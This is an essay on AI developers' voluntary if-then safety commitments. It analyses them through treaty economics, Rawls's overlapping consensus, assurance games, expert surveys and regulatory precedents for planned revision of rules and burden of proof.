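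Kolstad and Ulph study a group of identical countries, each of which can pollute or abate. Polluting gives a country a benefit of 1 and does damage of γ to every country, including itself. Since γ is less than 1, no country will abate alone. But the total damage from one country's pollution is more than 1, so they would all be better off if they all abated.

A treaty's n members will abate only if nγ is at least 1, so that together they save at least as much as each one gives up. If the treaty has more members than this requires, any one of them can leave and pollute while the rest keep abating. So the treaty shrinks to the smallest number of members that still makes abatement worthwhile. That number is lower when damage is worse, so treaties in this model have the fewest members when countries need them most.

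An invented case shows the effect of learning. It has ten countries, and γ is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.6. Kolstad and Ulph's formulas give these results, where a total closer to zero is better.

| When the countries learn the damage | Average number of members | Average total net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| After everyone has acted | 3 | −19.25 |
| Before they decide whether to join | 4.5 | −20.75 |
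| After joining, but before acting | 2 | −22.5 |

If the countries know the damage before they join, seven of them join when it is low and only two when it is high. Average membership goes up, but the countries are worse off on average because the treaty is so small when the damage is high. If they join before they learn the damage, only two join, and those two abate only if the damage turns out to be high.

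Kolstad and Ulph find the same pattern more generally. Learning before joining raises expected membership but lowers expected welfare, and learning between joining and acting almost certainly lowers both. The second result is awkward for if-then commitments, because a developer signs, then tests its models, and then decides how to respond to the results.

Even so, the analogy is loose. Kolstad and Ulph's countries all start with the same forecast, so there are no optimists or pessimists among them. Few join the treaty because countries would rather benefit from others' efforts. In the calculation above, everyone signs and the problem arises later. Kolstad and Ulph's countries also can't leave after learning if they joined beforehand. Ulph calls this fixed membership in *International environmental agreements, uncertainty and learning*, and contrasts it with variable membership, where countries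 decide again in each period. A voluntary AI commitment is closer to variable membership, because a company can withdraw after seeing its test results.

The type of uncertainty also matters. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, distinguishes systematic uncertainty from distributional uncertainty. In AI, the systematic question is how dangerous a capability will be, and the distributional question is which company will have to pay for the safeguards. In an earlier model of distributional uncertainty by Na and Shin, which Kolstad and Ulph summarize, three countries know the total benefit of an agreement but not how they will share it. All three join if they have to decide before finding out, but they never all join if they find out first. This is close to a mathematical version of the veil of uncertainty, though Kolstad and Ulph point out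 that full membership depends on having only three countries.

Later work weakens the case against learning. Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus (2018), in *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements*, used nearly the same set-up but let the countries dislike risk. If they dislike it strongly enough, they usually do better by waiting to join until they know the damage. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, proposed payments between countries, which reduce the harm from learning and may turn it into a gain.

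None of this is a reason for AI developers to avoid testing their models. More information can never leave someone who decides alone worse off, because they can ignore it, but it can do harm when several parties each respond to it in their own interest. Without evaluations, the optimist would lose the assurance that he has to act on the promise only if the danger is real.

### What the calculation leaves out

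The calculation assumes it will be clear when the threshold has been reached, but evaluations are often ambiguous. An optimist who doesn't want to pay for the safeguards may never need to abandon his commitment openly. He can argue that the test was too easy, or that the model hasn't quite reached the threshold. His forecast then matters again, because someone who was sure the capability was decades away will want stronger evidence that it has arrived.

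He might also change his mind about the price, v, which the calculation holds fixed at 40. After being wrong about what a model can do, he may wonder whether he was wrong about the danger too. He could also become less worried if earlier warnings turn out to have been exaggerated.

The cost of the safeguards also varies, rising if rivals keep going while the developer waits and falling if the developer has prepared. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and other safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. Suppose that spending 10 on early preparation would cut c from 100 to 50. The pessimist expects this to save her 30, so she prepares, but the optimist expects it to save him only 1, so he doesn't. If he values the safeguards at 80, he would have complied had he prepared, but at a cost of 100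 he has a reason to leave. Disagreement about likelihood can therefore still do some harm by leaving optimists unprepared.

The parties can also agree about the danger but disagree about the price. A company bears the full cost of its own delay, while the safeguards mostly protect people outside it. Two managers could agree that a catastrophe would cost the world $100 billion. If one counts all of that and the other counts only the company's share, they will put very different values on v.

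The calculation also leaves out time. It assumes that a party signs once and is then either in or out, but real agreements can expire. Barbara Koremenos's *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) tests its predictions on a random sample of international agreements and finds that states are more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they are more uncertain about the future. An expiry date lets a party leave without breaking its word, so a commitment with one may attract more signatories but bind them for less time.

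Finally, the exit cost, s, combines different reasons for keeping a promise. One company may keep its promise because it fears losing customers or being sued, and another because its managers think they ought to. The calculation gives both the same s. But if customers lose interest or the threat of a lawsuit disappears, only the second company still has a reason to keep its promise.

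## Whether support rests on principle or on convenience

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished two kinds of support for an agreement. In a modus vivendi, each party keeps the agreement only while the balance of power or interests makes that worthwhile. In an overlapping consensus, each party supports the agreement on principle, for reasons drawn from its own outlook. Rawls wanted to know how a democracy holds together when its citizens disagree about religion and morality, but his distinction also helps outsiders judge how far to trust a developer that has signed a safety commitment.

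### Rawls's test

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) begins with what he calls the fact of pluralism. Free people hold opposed views about what makes a life worth living, and a government could make them all share one view only through oppression. He therefore looks for a narrower set of moral principles that they can share, which he calls a political conception of justice. These principles cover a society's main institutions, including its basic rights and liberties, and don't depend on any one religion or philosophy.

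In Rawls's example, one person supports the shared principles because her religion teaches that faith must be free. Another derives them from the moral philosophy of Kant or Mill. A third has no wider theory but thinks that political values such as liberty and fairness normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. Rawls compares the principles to theorems that follow from all three outlooks. He made the idea central to *Political Liberalism* (Rawls, 2005), the expanded edition of his 1993 book. In it, a just society no longer needs citizens to share their basic moral beliefs.

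Rawls's model of a modus vivendi is a treaty between two rival states, written so that neither gains by breaking it. Each state keeps the treaty out of national interest, which for Rawls includes concern for its reputation. Each would still pursue its own interests at the other's expense if conditions changed.

Religious toleration in the sixteenth century was this kind of arrangement. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They might tolerate each other while neither could win, but whichever side became dominant would have stopped tolerating the other. French history, which Rawls doesn't discuss, shows how this could happen. In 1598, the Edict of Nantes ended decades of civil war by granting Protestants limited rights of worship, and the settlement also let them hold fortified towns. The crown took away their military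 power in the 1620s, and Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685.

Rawls's test, which follows from this example, is whether each side would keep the agreement if its relative power grew, even to dominance. People who would keep it support it on its merits. He doesn't require everyone to pass. If those who would fail are a small minority and likely to remain one, the rest can be confident that the agreement will last.

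Rawls also doubts whether some sincere moral theories could pass the test. A utilitarian wants whatever produces the most welfare overall, and Rawls cannot rule out that restricting some people's liberties would sometimes produce more. A utilitarian may defend liberty for years without considering personal advantage, and still abandon it if restricting it would produce more welfare.

### How a truce can become a principle

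Toleration eventually became a principle for many people whose ancestors had accepted it as a truce. Rawls explains this by noting that most people haven't worked out whether their religion or philosophy entails, merely permits or contradicts the political principles they live under. They can therefore come to value the principles for the good they do. If they later notice a conflict, they may revise their wider beliefs instead of giving up the principles.

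Rawls thinks liberal principles encourage people who first accept them for convenience to support them on principle. These principles settle basic rights once and for all, so nobody has to fear losing them after the next election. People can also follow and check the reasoning behind public decisions, and the habit of settling disputes this way makes them more willing to compromise. Above all, each side sees the other doing its part. Rawls assumes that people will follow arrangements they think are fair if they are reasonably sure others will too, and that their trust grows as cooperation continues. He suggests that people find it hard to believe that neighbours they have long cooperated with on fair terms are damned. He expects the move from convenience to principle to take generations.

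### Whether the reasons have to be shared

Sunstein distinguished his idea from Rawls's overlapping consensus, in which people with different starting points agree on abstract principles of justice. Sunstein was more interested in agreement on particular results among people who may not share even those principles. An exact if-then commitment is closer to Sunstein's kind of agreement. But his idea mainly explains how people reach an agreement, while Rawls's test concerns whether they will keep it.

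Convergence theorists such as Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier think Rawls asks people to share too much. He lets citizens accept the political principles for different reasons, but expects them to settle basic constitutional questions with reasons drawn from those shared principles. On the convergence theorists' view, a rule is justified if each person has sufficient reason of her own to accept it, even if nobody else finds that reason convincing. A religious citizen can support a law on religious grounds and her atheist neighbour on others. Gaus still wanted people to treat the rule as a moral one, which they would feel guilty about breaking, so he was not defending every bargain that happens to hold.

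If-then commitments suit convergence theory well. A pessimist can support testing models for weapons knowledge because she fears a catastrophe, and an optimist can support it because he regards it as ordinary quality control. Neither has to accept the other's reason, but they need to agree on how to tell whether a model has reached the threshold. Rawls considers an agreement on principles "worthless" unless the parties also agree on how to assess the evidence when applying those principles. His objection applies to an optimist and a pessimist who sign the same threshold but trust different tests.

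Thrasher and Vallier (2015), in *The Fragility of Consensus*, argue that Rawls's agreement is itself easy to break because it depends on people being sure of one another. They illustrate this with a game in which two sides each choose whether to comply with shared principles. The table gives one side's payoffs, and the other side's mirror them.

| | The other side complies | The other side does not |
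|---|---|---|
| Comply | 4 | 2 |
| Don't comply | 3 | 3 |

Both sides do best when both comply, so neither wants to cheat, but a side that complies alone gets the worst result. If q is the chance that the other side will comply, complying is worth 4q + 2(1 − q), which is more than the 3 from not complying only if q is above one half. Two well-meaning parties can therefore both fail to comply because each doubts that the other will.

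In a larger group, the doubt can spread. Suppose five developers are all willing to keep a commitment. The first will stay only if it thinks all four others are complying, the second if at least three are, the third if at least two are, and the fourth if at least one is. The fifth will comply whatever happens. If the others hear a false rumour that the fifth has cheated, the first leaves. The second now counts only two others and leaves too, which causes the third and then the fourth to leave, so only the fifth still complies.

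In Rawls's later theory, citizens reassure one another by arguing in public from their shared political values. Thrasher and Vallier think this works only if people already share far more beliefs and aims than he was entitled to assume. They instead propose what game theorists call a choreographer, a signal that everyone can see and has reason to follow. Drivers can cross a junction safely by following a traffic light, without knowing one another's values. An outside evaluator who published every company's results might do something similar for AI developers.

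Fryfogle (2018) argues in *The Fragility of Convergence* that deep disagreement also undermines the assurance convergence theory offers. It is harder to predict whether someone will keep a rule if you don't share, or perhaps even understand, her reason for keeping it.

Better assurance helps only parties who prefer mutual compliance to getting ahead alone. If a company would get 5 by racing on while its rivals waited, and the other payoffs stayed the same, it would do better to cheat whether or not they complied, so assurance of their compliance would not change its decision. Whether a company prefers mutual compliance or getting ahead alone depends on why it signed.

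### What a developer's reasons can withstand

A developer might adopt an if-then commitment because its managers believe in the danger, because it wants a good reputation, because it hopes to avoid stricter laws or because it needs a plan. Most companies probably have several of these reasons. Outsiders can't easily tell the reasons apart, because they all lead to the same document and much the same behaviour until a model reaches the threshold.

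For a developer, the test has to cover losing power as well as gaining it. Catholics and Protestants were most dangerous to toleration when they grew stronger. A developer with a long lead may be able to pause for three months and stay ahead, while one that has just been overtaken may think it would not survive a pause. But the leader will probably reach the threshold first and may have the most sales to lose.

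Belief in the danger survives both changes best. Managers who think it wrong to sell a model that coaches novices in making weapons have the same reason to hold it back whether their company is first or fifth. They might still go ahead if they thought stopping would only give the lead to someone less careful, which is the case METR's escape clause was meant to cover. Going ahead for that reason isn't necessarily bad faith, since Rawls's citizens also do their part only if they have reasonable assurance that others will. But a company looking for an excuse would make the same claim about its rivals.

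Reputation is weaker support, and Rawls's treaty example places it on the side of convenience. It holds a company to its promise only while the people whose opinion matters to the company care about the promise. A company whose model is clearly the best may keep its customers even if it disappoints them. A company that is running out of money may care more about investors who want it to catch up.

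When a company makes a voluntary promise in the hope of avoiding stricter laws, its reason for keeping the promise depends more on politics than on competitors. The promise may persuade legislators that they don't need to act. It stops being useful in this way if legislators lose interest, and it has failed if they pass stricter laws anyway, though those laws may require what the company had already offered. A larger company may have more influence over legislators, so a company's position matters indirectly.

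The need to plan gives a company a reason to have a safety framework whether it leads or follows its rivals, because staff need to know which tests to run and which safeguards to start building. But this reason supports only part of the commitment. Sensible people revise their plans when circumstances change, so the need for a plan gives a company no reason to stick to the old one when a rival launches a better model and the plan requires a delay.

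Managers who sincerely believe in the danger may still abandon the commitment if they weigh that danger against the cost of the safeguards. In the earlier calculation, someone who supports the commitment on principle should comply even when the exit cost is zero. Managers who value the safeguards at 120 pass this test when the safeguards cost 100. But if a rival catches up and delay becomes more expensive, raising the cost to 150, they will abandon the commitment without having changed their minds about the danger.

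Rawls's worry about utilitarians also applies to Karnofsky's proposal, since he asks whether safeguards reduce expected damage by more than they cost. A manager who follows that test has a commitment that depends on the cost. If she values the safeguards at far more than they cost, no ordinary change in the market will change her decision. If she thinks the case is close, her company's competitive position may decide it. Other managers treat adequate safeguards as a condition of selling the model, just as an engineer won't sign off on a bridge that fails its load test. They don't redo the calculation each time the cost changes.

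Rawls could tolerate a few citizens who supported liberty only for convenience, because they were a tiny share of millions. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so even one that signed for convenience could put the rest under pressure. Having one such company may matter more than the industry's average sincerity.

A developer's support might also shift from convenience to principle, as support for toleration did. Staff who began testing for dangerous capabilities because a policy required it may come to regard it as part of doing the job properly. Most of them probably have no complete theory of AI risk, so if testing conflicts with their other opinions, they might change those opinions and keep testing. This shift is more likely for testing than for delay, because people learn to value an arrangement by living with it, and a company that has never reached a threshold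 has no experience of waiting. Its rivals haven't seen it wait either, so they have little reason to trust that it will. Support for toleration also had generations to develop, while a developer may have only a few years before it reaches the threshold.

### Citizens, companies and forecasts

One objection to using Rawls in this way is that he was writing about citizens with different moral doctrines, not companies with different forecasts. In *Justice as fairness*, Rawls (2001) describes political society as closed, because people enter it by birth and leave it only by death, and contrasts it with voluntary associations. A company can join an if-then commitment, rewrite it or withdraw from it. It can also go bankrupt or get a new chief executive who never cared about the commitment. Rawls hoped to extend his principles to relations between states and to associations within a state, but he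 treated these as further problems.

In his 1987 essay, Rawls accepts that groups may often reach a working consensus out of self-interest rather than principle, as long as the framework of basic institutions around them has moral support. By that standard, a company does nothing shameful by signing an if-then commitment for business reasons, but it needs a legal and political framework that doesn't depend on the same reasons.

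Rawls thought that disagreement about religion and morality would last as long as people were free, whereas a model that reaches the threshold would settle much of the dispute between optimists and pessimists. An overlapping consensus is also an agreement on moral principles, which are much broader than a rule about biological weapons tests. Optimists and pessimists may share a moral principle behind that rule, such as that nobody should expose strangers to a catastrophe for profit. If they do, their support for the rule could survive even if one side's forecast proves wrong, but signing the commitment doesn't by itself show that they share the principle.

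Rawls might also have disliked one argument for if-then commitments. He thought a conception of justice was "political in the wrong way" if it was designed as a workable compromise between existing interests. Karnofsky recommends his weapons example partly because it could be an appealing compromise between people with known and opposed views. A policy can reasonably begin this way, and Rawls allowed that even liberal principles could begin as a modus vivendi. But the appeal of the compromise is not evidence that people support it on principle.

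So the objection refutes any claim that if-then commitments already amount to an overlapping consensus. It is much weaker against the test, which requires only that the parties' power can change and that some of their reasons depend on that power. Both conditions hold for companies, probably more than for citizens.

### Where people with opposed forecasts agree

*How I Approach AI Policy* (FAI, 2025), a post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes two camps with very different forecasts. Some people expect AI systems that can do all human intellectual work to arrive soon, while others think this is impossible or refuse to take it seriously. Yet a few prominent people from opposite sides have found policies they all support.

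In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly surpass humans. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, predicting that AI would spread gradually, like electricity or the internet. Members of both groups then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), in which three *AI 2027* authors give 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for AI that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

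They nevertheless agree that the law should require developers to disclose their safety measures, and that independent auditors should evaluate models during training and at the end of it. They want stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also think that nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, and that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous whether or not it led to superintelligence.

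This is good evidence that people can agree on policies even when their forecasts differ. The two groups didn't reach agreement by settling on a date halfway between their own, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, has a section on why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. Their agreement would probably pass Rawls's test as well. Neither group has an obvious reason to drop independent audits if its own view of AI became dominant, though the *AI 2027* team might then ask for much more.

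But Kapoor and colleagues would not have to delay a product themselves, and they say almost nothing about how much a developer should give up for safety. They don't name a capability at which a developer should stop, or say how long it should wait for safeguards. They agree on ways of finding out what is happening, which are useful whichever forecast is right and would burden developers much less than a long pause.

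An older survey, which included people who worked for developers, asked about stopping. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. They responded to 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. On average, 85.2 percent agreed with each practice. Ninety-eight percent agreed that companies should test for dangerous capabilities, and 92.2 percent agreed that companies should pause training if they found sufficiently dangerous ones.

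The company employees supported pausing less strongly than the other groups did. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), they averaged 1.36, while respondents from universities and from civil society each averaged 1.91. Yet across all 50 statements, the employees agreed more than either of the other groups. This is what one would expect if the people who stood to lose from a pause had more doubts about it. But the difference on pausing wasn't statistically significant, and the groups were small.

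There are other reasons to treat the headline figures with caution. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised the level of agreement, and they point out that it remained an open question what a company should do after finding a dangerous capability. They chose people with a record in AI safety and governance, and admit that this probably favoured experts they already knew. They also did not ask respondents when they expected dangerous capabilities to arrive, so the survey can't show that optimists and pessimists agreed, let alone that they agreed on principle.

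Third-party audits had the support of 98 percent of respondents, but only 59 percent agreed that companies should scrutinize one another's models. Even fewer, 42.1 percent, agreed that a company should notify other companies before deploying a powerful model, the lowest figure for any statement. If developers need assurance that their competitors are keeping their promises, these experts were much more likely to support getting it from outsiders than from the competitors themselves.

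## Rules designed to be revised when evidence arrives

An if-then commitment has to last while the people who made it keep learning about AI. Some of what they learn ought to change it, since a threshold that looked sensible in 2023 may turn out to be wrong. Regulators of air pollution, aircraft and medicines have dealt with this problem for decades. A few plan to revise a rule when they first write it, which scholars of regulation call planned adaptation.

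IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), the report of a conference in London, applies the term only to rules that meet two conditions. The people who write the rule must commit from the start to re-evaluating it, which takes more than a promise to look at it again some day. They must also set up a systematic way to gather new information for that purpose.

### From the first rule to the revision

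McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, describe how the United States revises its air-quality standards, which they consider probably the most fully developed case of planned revision. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the amount of a pollutant in outdoor air, then monitors the air while researchers study the pollutant's effects on health. The Clean Air Act requires a review of the limit every five years, whether or not anyone has found a problem. EPA research staff summarize the new evidence, and a committee of outside scientists checks the summary. The agency's policy officials wait for this check before considering whether to recommend a different limit to the head of the EPA, who decides.

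For soot and dust, the reviews changed which particles the EPA regulated as well as the limit. It began by regulating the total amount of particles in the air, because people worried about visible black smoke. When studies linked ill health most strongly to smaller particles, it switched to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress paid for extra research timed to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues think planned reviews encourage this kind of work, because people have little reason to fund studies of a rule that will never change.

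The simplest way to trigger a revision is to set a date, but events can also trigger one. Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave set out a general method in *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Policy-Making* (2001). Policymakers choose a basic policy, then list the conditions it needs to succeed and the ways it could fail. They address some of the weaknesses immediately. For the rest, they choose signposts (facts to monitor) and triggers (signpost values that require action). The response may be a small adjustment or, if the policy's main assumptions no longer hold, a complete reassessment.

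An if-then commitment fits this scheme fairly well. The signpost is a model's performance on capability evaluations, the trigger is the threshold, and the safeguards are the response. Most frameworks also allow for reassessment, since the developer can rewrite the threshold. Adding safeguards when a model reaches the threshold follows the rule, while moving the threshold changes it, even if the developer describes both as adapting to evidence.

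The trigger also has to come early enough to leave time for a response. *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018), a study of flooding in New Zealand, separates the point at which planners must change course from the later point at which flooding becomes harmful. An earlier signal warns them that the decision is approaching. If planners waited until flooding was harmful before designing a sea wall, the wall would be finished too late to prevent the first damage.

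The arithmetic for an AI developer is similar. If H is the test score at which a model becomes dangerous, r is the monthly rise in scores and t is the number of months needed to prepare the safeguards, work has to start at a score of

H − r × t

Suppose that the threshold H is 90, scores rise by 5 points a month and the safeguards take six months to build. The developer then has to start at 60. If scores rise by 8 points a month, it has to start at 42, while someone who expects 1 point a month would wait until 84. So the parties can leave open when a model will reach the threshold, but they can't decide when to start preparing without some forecast of how fast models will improve, and that reopens part of the question of likelihood.

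### Why so few rules work this way

McCray and colleagues searched US federal regulation, mainly of health, safety and the environment, for examples of planned adaptation. They found 32 initiatives that supposedly involved reviewing old rules, but only five qualified as planned adaptation. They excluded more than half because they couldn't confirm that the agency had carried them out, or because they hadn't involved substantive changes to rules. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years.

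Others met only half of the definition. Some agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence about them. Some gathered evidence but didn't use it to change rules. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on how well its past rules had worked, but its staff didn't know of any case in which the agency had used the studies to adjust a rule.

The five that qualified were air-quality standards, air safety, monitoring of medicines already on sale, and two sets of nutrition guidelines, one for people and one for animals. Even these worked unevenly. The EPA missed its five-year deadlines, and several reviews began only after someone sued. The drug programme relied on busy doctors to suspect and report that a medicine was causing harm. Reviews of the nutrition guidelines became irregular when the agencies that paid for them cut back.

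The survey was exploratory, and McCray and colleagues say there may be more examples. But five seems low, given that presidents of both parties had been ordering agencies to review old rules since the 1970s. Agencies had reasons to resist these reviews. Companies may wonder why they should comply with a rule that could soon disappear, and an agency that changes its mind can look weak or open to political pressure. Reviews also take money from new work. At the London conference, Kenneth Oye added that companies like predictable rules and worry that revisions will only make the rules stricter.

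In the most prominent cases, outsiders imposed the arrangement. Congress required the EPA's air-quality reviews. It also made the National Transportation Safety Board independent in 1975, after DC-10 cargo doors had failed and critics accused the aviation regulator of resisting the Board's recommendations. In *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*, a draft report for a federal advisory body, Bennear and Wiener (2021) found that agencies were more likely to carry out periodic reviews when a statute specifically required them. AI companies wrote their own review clauses, so this evidence is a reason not to assume they will use them regularly.

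All five programmes also separated the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. The Safety Board, for example, investigates crashes but doesn't certify aircraft. An AI developer usually does both jobs itself. Wiener and Bennear (2019), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, warn that when an agency reviews a single rule of its own, the review mainly helps to reduce that rule's costs. A developer reviewing its own framework is in much the same position, with the added difficulty that it pays the costs it is considering cutting.

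### What happens when triggers are vague

American agencies that manage land, water and wildlife have long experience with triggers because they often practise adaptive management, in which they act on their best guess, monitor the result and adjust. An agency can then approve a project despite uncertainty about the harm, on the understanding that it will respond if the harm appears. Martin Nie and Courtney Schultz, in *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (2012), treat triggers as a way to hold the agency to that understanding. Their triggers are very close to if-then commitments, since they are negotiated in advance and commit the agency to a response if monitoring shows a particular result.

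Agencies that use adaptive management often keep the freedom to adjust later without promising to do so, a practice Robert Fischman and J. B. Ruhl call "AM-lite". For *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies* (2016), they analysed the federal court opinions on adaptive management published up to the start of 2015. The failings that courts criticized most were unclear objectives and processes, missing monitoring thresholds, and thresholds that didn't lead to any defined action.

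In 2005, the US Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that two large water projects in California wouldn't jeopardize the delta smelt, a small fish, partly because it had a plan for responding if the species got into trouble. The plan had triggers, such as the number of smelt caught at the pumps. If monitoring showed that a trigger had been reached, the plan required only that a group of biologists meet to discuss the problem. They might recommend pumping less water, and a team of managers could then accept or reject the advice. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne* (2007), a federal judge ruled that the Service could use adaptive management but couldn't lawfully rely on future protection that nobody had to provide.

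Courts don't require adaptive plans to be completely precise. In *Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership v. Salazar* (2010), an appeals court approved an adaptive plan for gas drilling in Wyoming. The judges accepted that the government could adjust the details later because it had set performance goals and limited how much land the companies could disturb at one time. Fischman and Ruhl found that courts often give agencies useful instructions on how to improve a plan, though American law leaves agencies broad discretion.

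Vague wording can also keep a review from starting. A 1980 law requires agencies to review, within ten years, any rule with a "significant" economic effect on a "substantial" number of small businesses. Bennear and Wiener cite a finding by Congress's audit office that agencies had used this vague wording to exempt their rules.

Much of this applies to AI. If a framework requires a company's leaders to meet and consider "appropriate" measures when a model reaches a threshold, the company's commitment is roughly like the Fish and Wildlife Service's. Outsiders may learn that the model has reached the threshold without learning what the company will do. The important difference is that a conservation group could take the Service to court, while no judge routinely checks whether a voluntary AI framework attaches real consequences to its thresholds.

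### Learning and loosening

Planned adaptation and precommitment have conflicting aims. A regulator who plans for revision expects people to know more later and wants the rule to change when they do, while someone who precommits expects the rule to become inconvenient and wants to prevent changes when it does. Developers want their if-then commitments to serve both aims, so they make the promise and reserve the right to revise it.

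The right to revise helps people accept the promise. Bennear and Wiener point out that the prospect of a review can break a deadlock, because people who dislike a rule know they will get another chance to argue about it. But they also warn that companies may resist complying with a rule in the hope that the next review will relax it. An optimist may therefore sign because of the revision clause and later use the same clause to escape the burden.

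American fuel-economy standards show how hard it can be to tell whether a rule was revised because of new evidence or simply weakened. In 2012, the government set targets for cars up to 2025 and scheduled a review partway through. By the time of the London conference, oil had become much cheaper, which weakened one of the original arguments for the targets, and John Graham of Indiana University predicted that the review might be politically difficult. In January 2017, a week before a new president took office, the EPA decided to keep the targets. In April 2018, the same agency decided they were too strict, and in 2020 the government cut the required yearly improvement from about 5 percent to 1.5 percent. Supporters of the change could point to fuel prices and weak sales of efficient cars. But much of the technical evidence had been available to both administrations, so the change of government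 probably explains part of the reversal.

An invented example gives some idea of how much loosening a learning clause can tolerate. Suppose that safeguards cost society 100. There is a 30 percent chance that later research will show they are worth only 20, and a 70 percent chance that they will prove to be worth 1,000. Dropping them in the first case saves 80, so the freedom to revise is worth 0.3 × 80 = 24 on average. Now suppose that the developer also misuses this freedom. In a fraction x of the cases where the safeguards are worth 1,000, it drops them anyway, losing 900 each time. The average loss is

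x × 0.7 × 900 = 630x

The clause does more good than harm only if x is below 24/630, or about 4 percent. If the valuable safeguards were worth 150 instead of 1,000, the average loss would be 35x, and the clause would do more good than harm unless the developer misused it more than about 69 percent of the time. A revision clause is therefore fairly safe for ordinary product rules but risky for rules meant to prevent catastrophes. Someone who takes catastrophe seriously should want it to be much harder to loosen a safeguard than to tighten one, although tightening can also be a mistake.

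It would help if outsiders could see what prompted a revision. New evidence that a capability is less dangerous than feared seems like a good reason to loosen a safeguard, and a rival's product launch seems like a bad one. But Karnofsky's cost-benefit test includes the cost of delay, so a rival's launch is relevant if it raises that cost. A company that wants to precommit has to decide beforehand not to change course because of some true facts about its costs, or at least not until outsiders have examined them.

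If a company revises its thresholds the week after an alarming evaluation, people will suspect that it is responding to that result. Revising on a fixed date, between models, rules this out. In *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021), an essay in The Regulatory Review, Bennear and Wiener say reviews should be more frequent where conditions change faster and the gains from learning are larger, and less frequent where reviews are costly. AI changes quickly, which favors short intervals, but these also give a company more chances to loosen its rules. Governments built revision into an older commitment, the ozone treaty, by attaching scheduled scientific reviews.

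### Deferral in constitutions and contracts

People who write constitutions also leave questions open on purpose. Rosalind Dixon and Tom Ginsburg study this in *Deciding Not to Decide* (2011), focusing on clauses that leave a matter for the legislature to settle "by law". Drafters may do this because agreement would take too long, or because they know too little and would probably get the answer wrong. Both reasons apply to AI safeguards. But a "by law" clause leaves the decision to a legislature, which the losing side can normally hope to control after an election. An AI framework usually leaves it to the company that will bear the cost.

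The drafters also have to decide what happens in the meantime. India's 1950 constitution made Hindi the country's official language but kept English in use for 15 years, after which Parliament could extend it. The choice of language was still disputed as the deadline approached. People in the south feared losing access to government jobs, and in 1963 Parliament passed a law that allowed English to continue. Deadly riots still broke out in Madras state in early 1965, and Parliament strengthened the guarantee two years later.

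In the American case, the interim rule did terrible harm. The constitution of 1787 barred Congress from prohibiting the import of enslaved people before 1808. Congress banned it from the first day it could, so the deferral ended on time. But for 20 years slave traders were protected from a national ban, and they brought tens of thousands of people to the United States. The delegates who put off the decision didn't suffer the harm it caused. The comparison is extreme, but people outside an AI company may also carry most of the risk while its managers wait to see whether a danger is real.

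*Agreeing to Disagree* (Ben-Shahar, 2004) examines a more ordinary case, contracts in which the parties left a term "to be agreed upon" because they couldn't settle it. If the parties never agree, American courts have usually refused to supply the term, even where they would readily have supplied it had the contract been silent. The judges infer from the clause that the parties haven't yet reached an agreement.

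Ben-Shahar proposes something between enforcing the whole contract and enforcing none of it. If a landlord and tenant settle everything except the rent, and reasonable rents range from $3,000 to $5,000 a month, either of them may enforce the lease, but only on the terms that most favour the other. The tenant can insist on moving in if she pays $5,000, and the landlord can hold her to the lease if he accepts $3,000. Neither can then complain that a court has imposed a compromise they refused. In one real case, a seller agreed to sell 16 acres of his 450-acre lot for $50,000 without specifying which 16. When he tried to back out, the court enforced the sale but let him choose the land.

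Under Ben-Shahar's rule, if the public tried to hold an AI developer to its framework's promise of "adequate" safeguards, it could demand only the least that anyone could reasonably call adequate. If the developer relied on the same wording to justify releasing a model, it would have to meet the most demanding reasonable reading. In practice, the developer decides what "adequate" means in both cases. A voluntary framework generally isn't an enforceable contract with the public, so nobody has to apply a rule that would favour the other side.

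### Whether waiting for evidence is neutral

Supporters often say an if-then commitment favours neither optimists nor pessimists. The AI newsletter Transformer called the approach "worldview-agnostic" during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to write safety plans and follow them.

Rules of this kind depend on accurate tests, as METR recognized in 2023. When a result is unclear, someone has to decide what the developer may do, and that choice determines who bears the consequences of the uncertainty. Suppose evaluators test ten dangerous models, correctly identify six and can't reach a conclusion about the other four. If the developer may proceed until someone shows danger, it releases those four without extra safeguards. If it has to show safety first, it holds them back, but it also holds back every harmless model with an unclear result.

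Medicines regulators generally choose the second default, since a company can't sell a new drug until it has produced evidence that the drug works and is acceptably safe. The European Medicines Agency has also tried approving drugs in stages, first for a limited group of patients who stand to benefit most, then for more people as evidence accumulates. This is also planned adaptation, but with the burden of proof on the company. An AI rule could similarly cap how widely a developer can deploy a model, or how much larger the next one can be, and raise the cap as test results come in.

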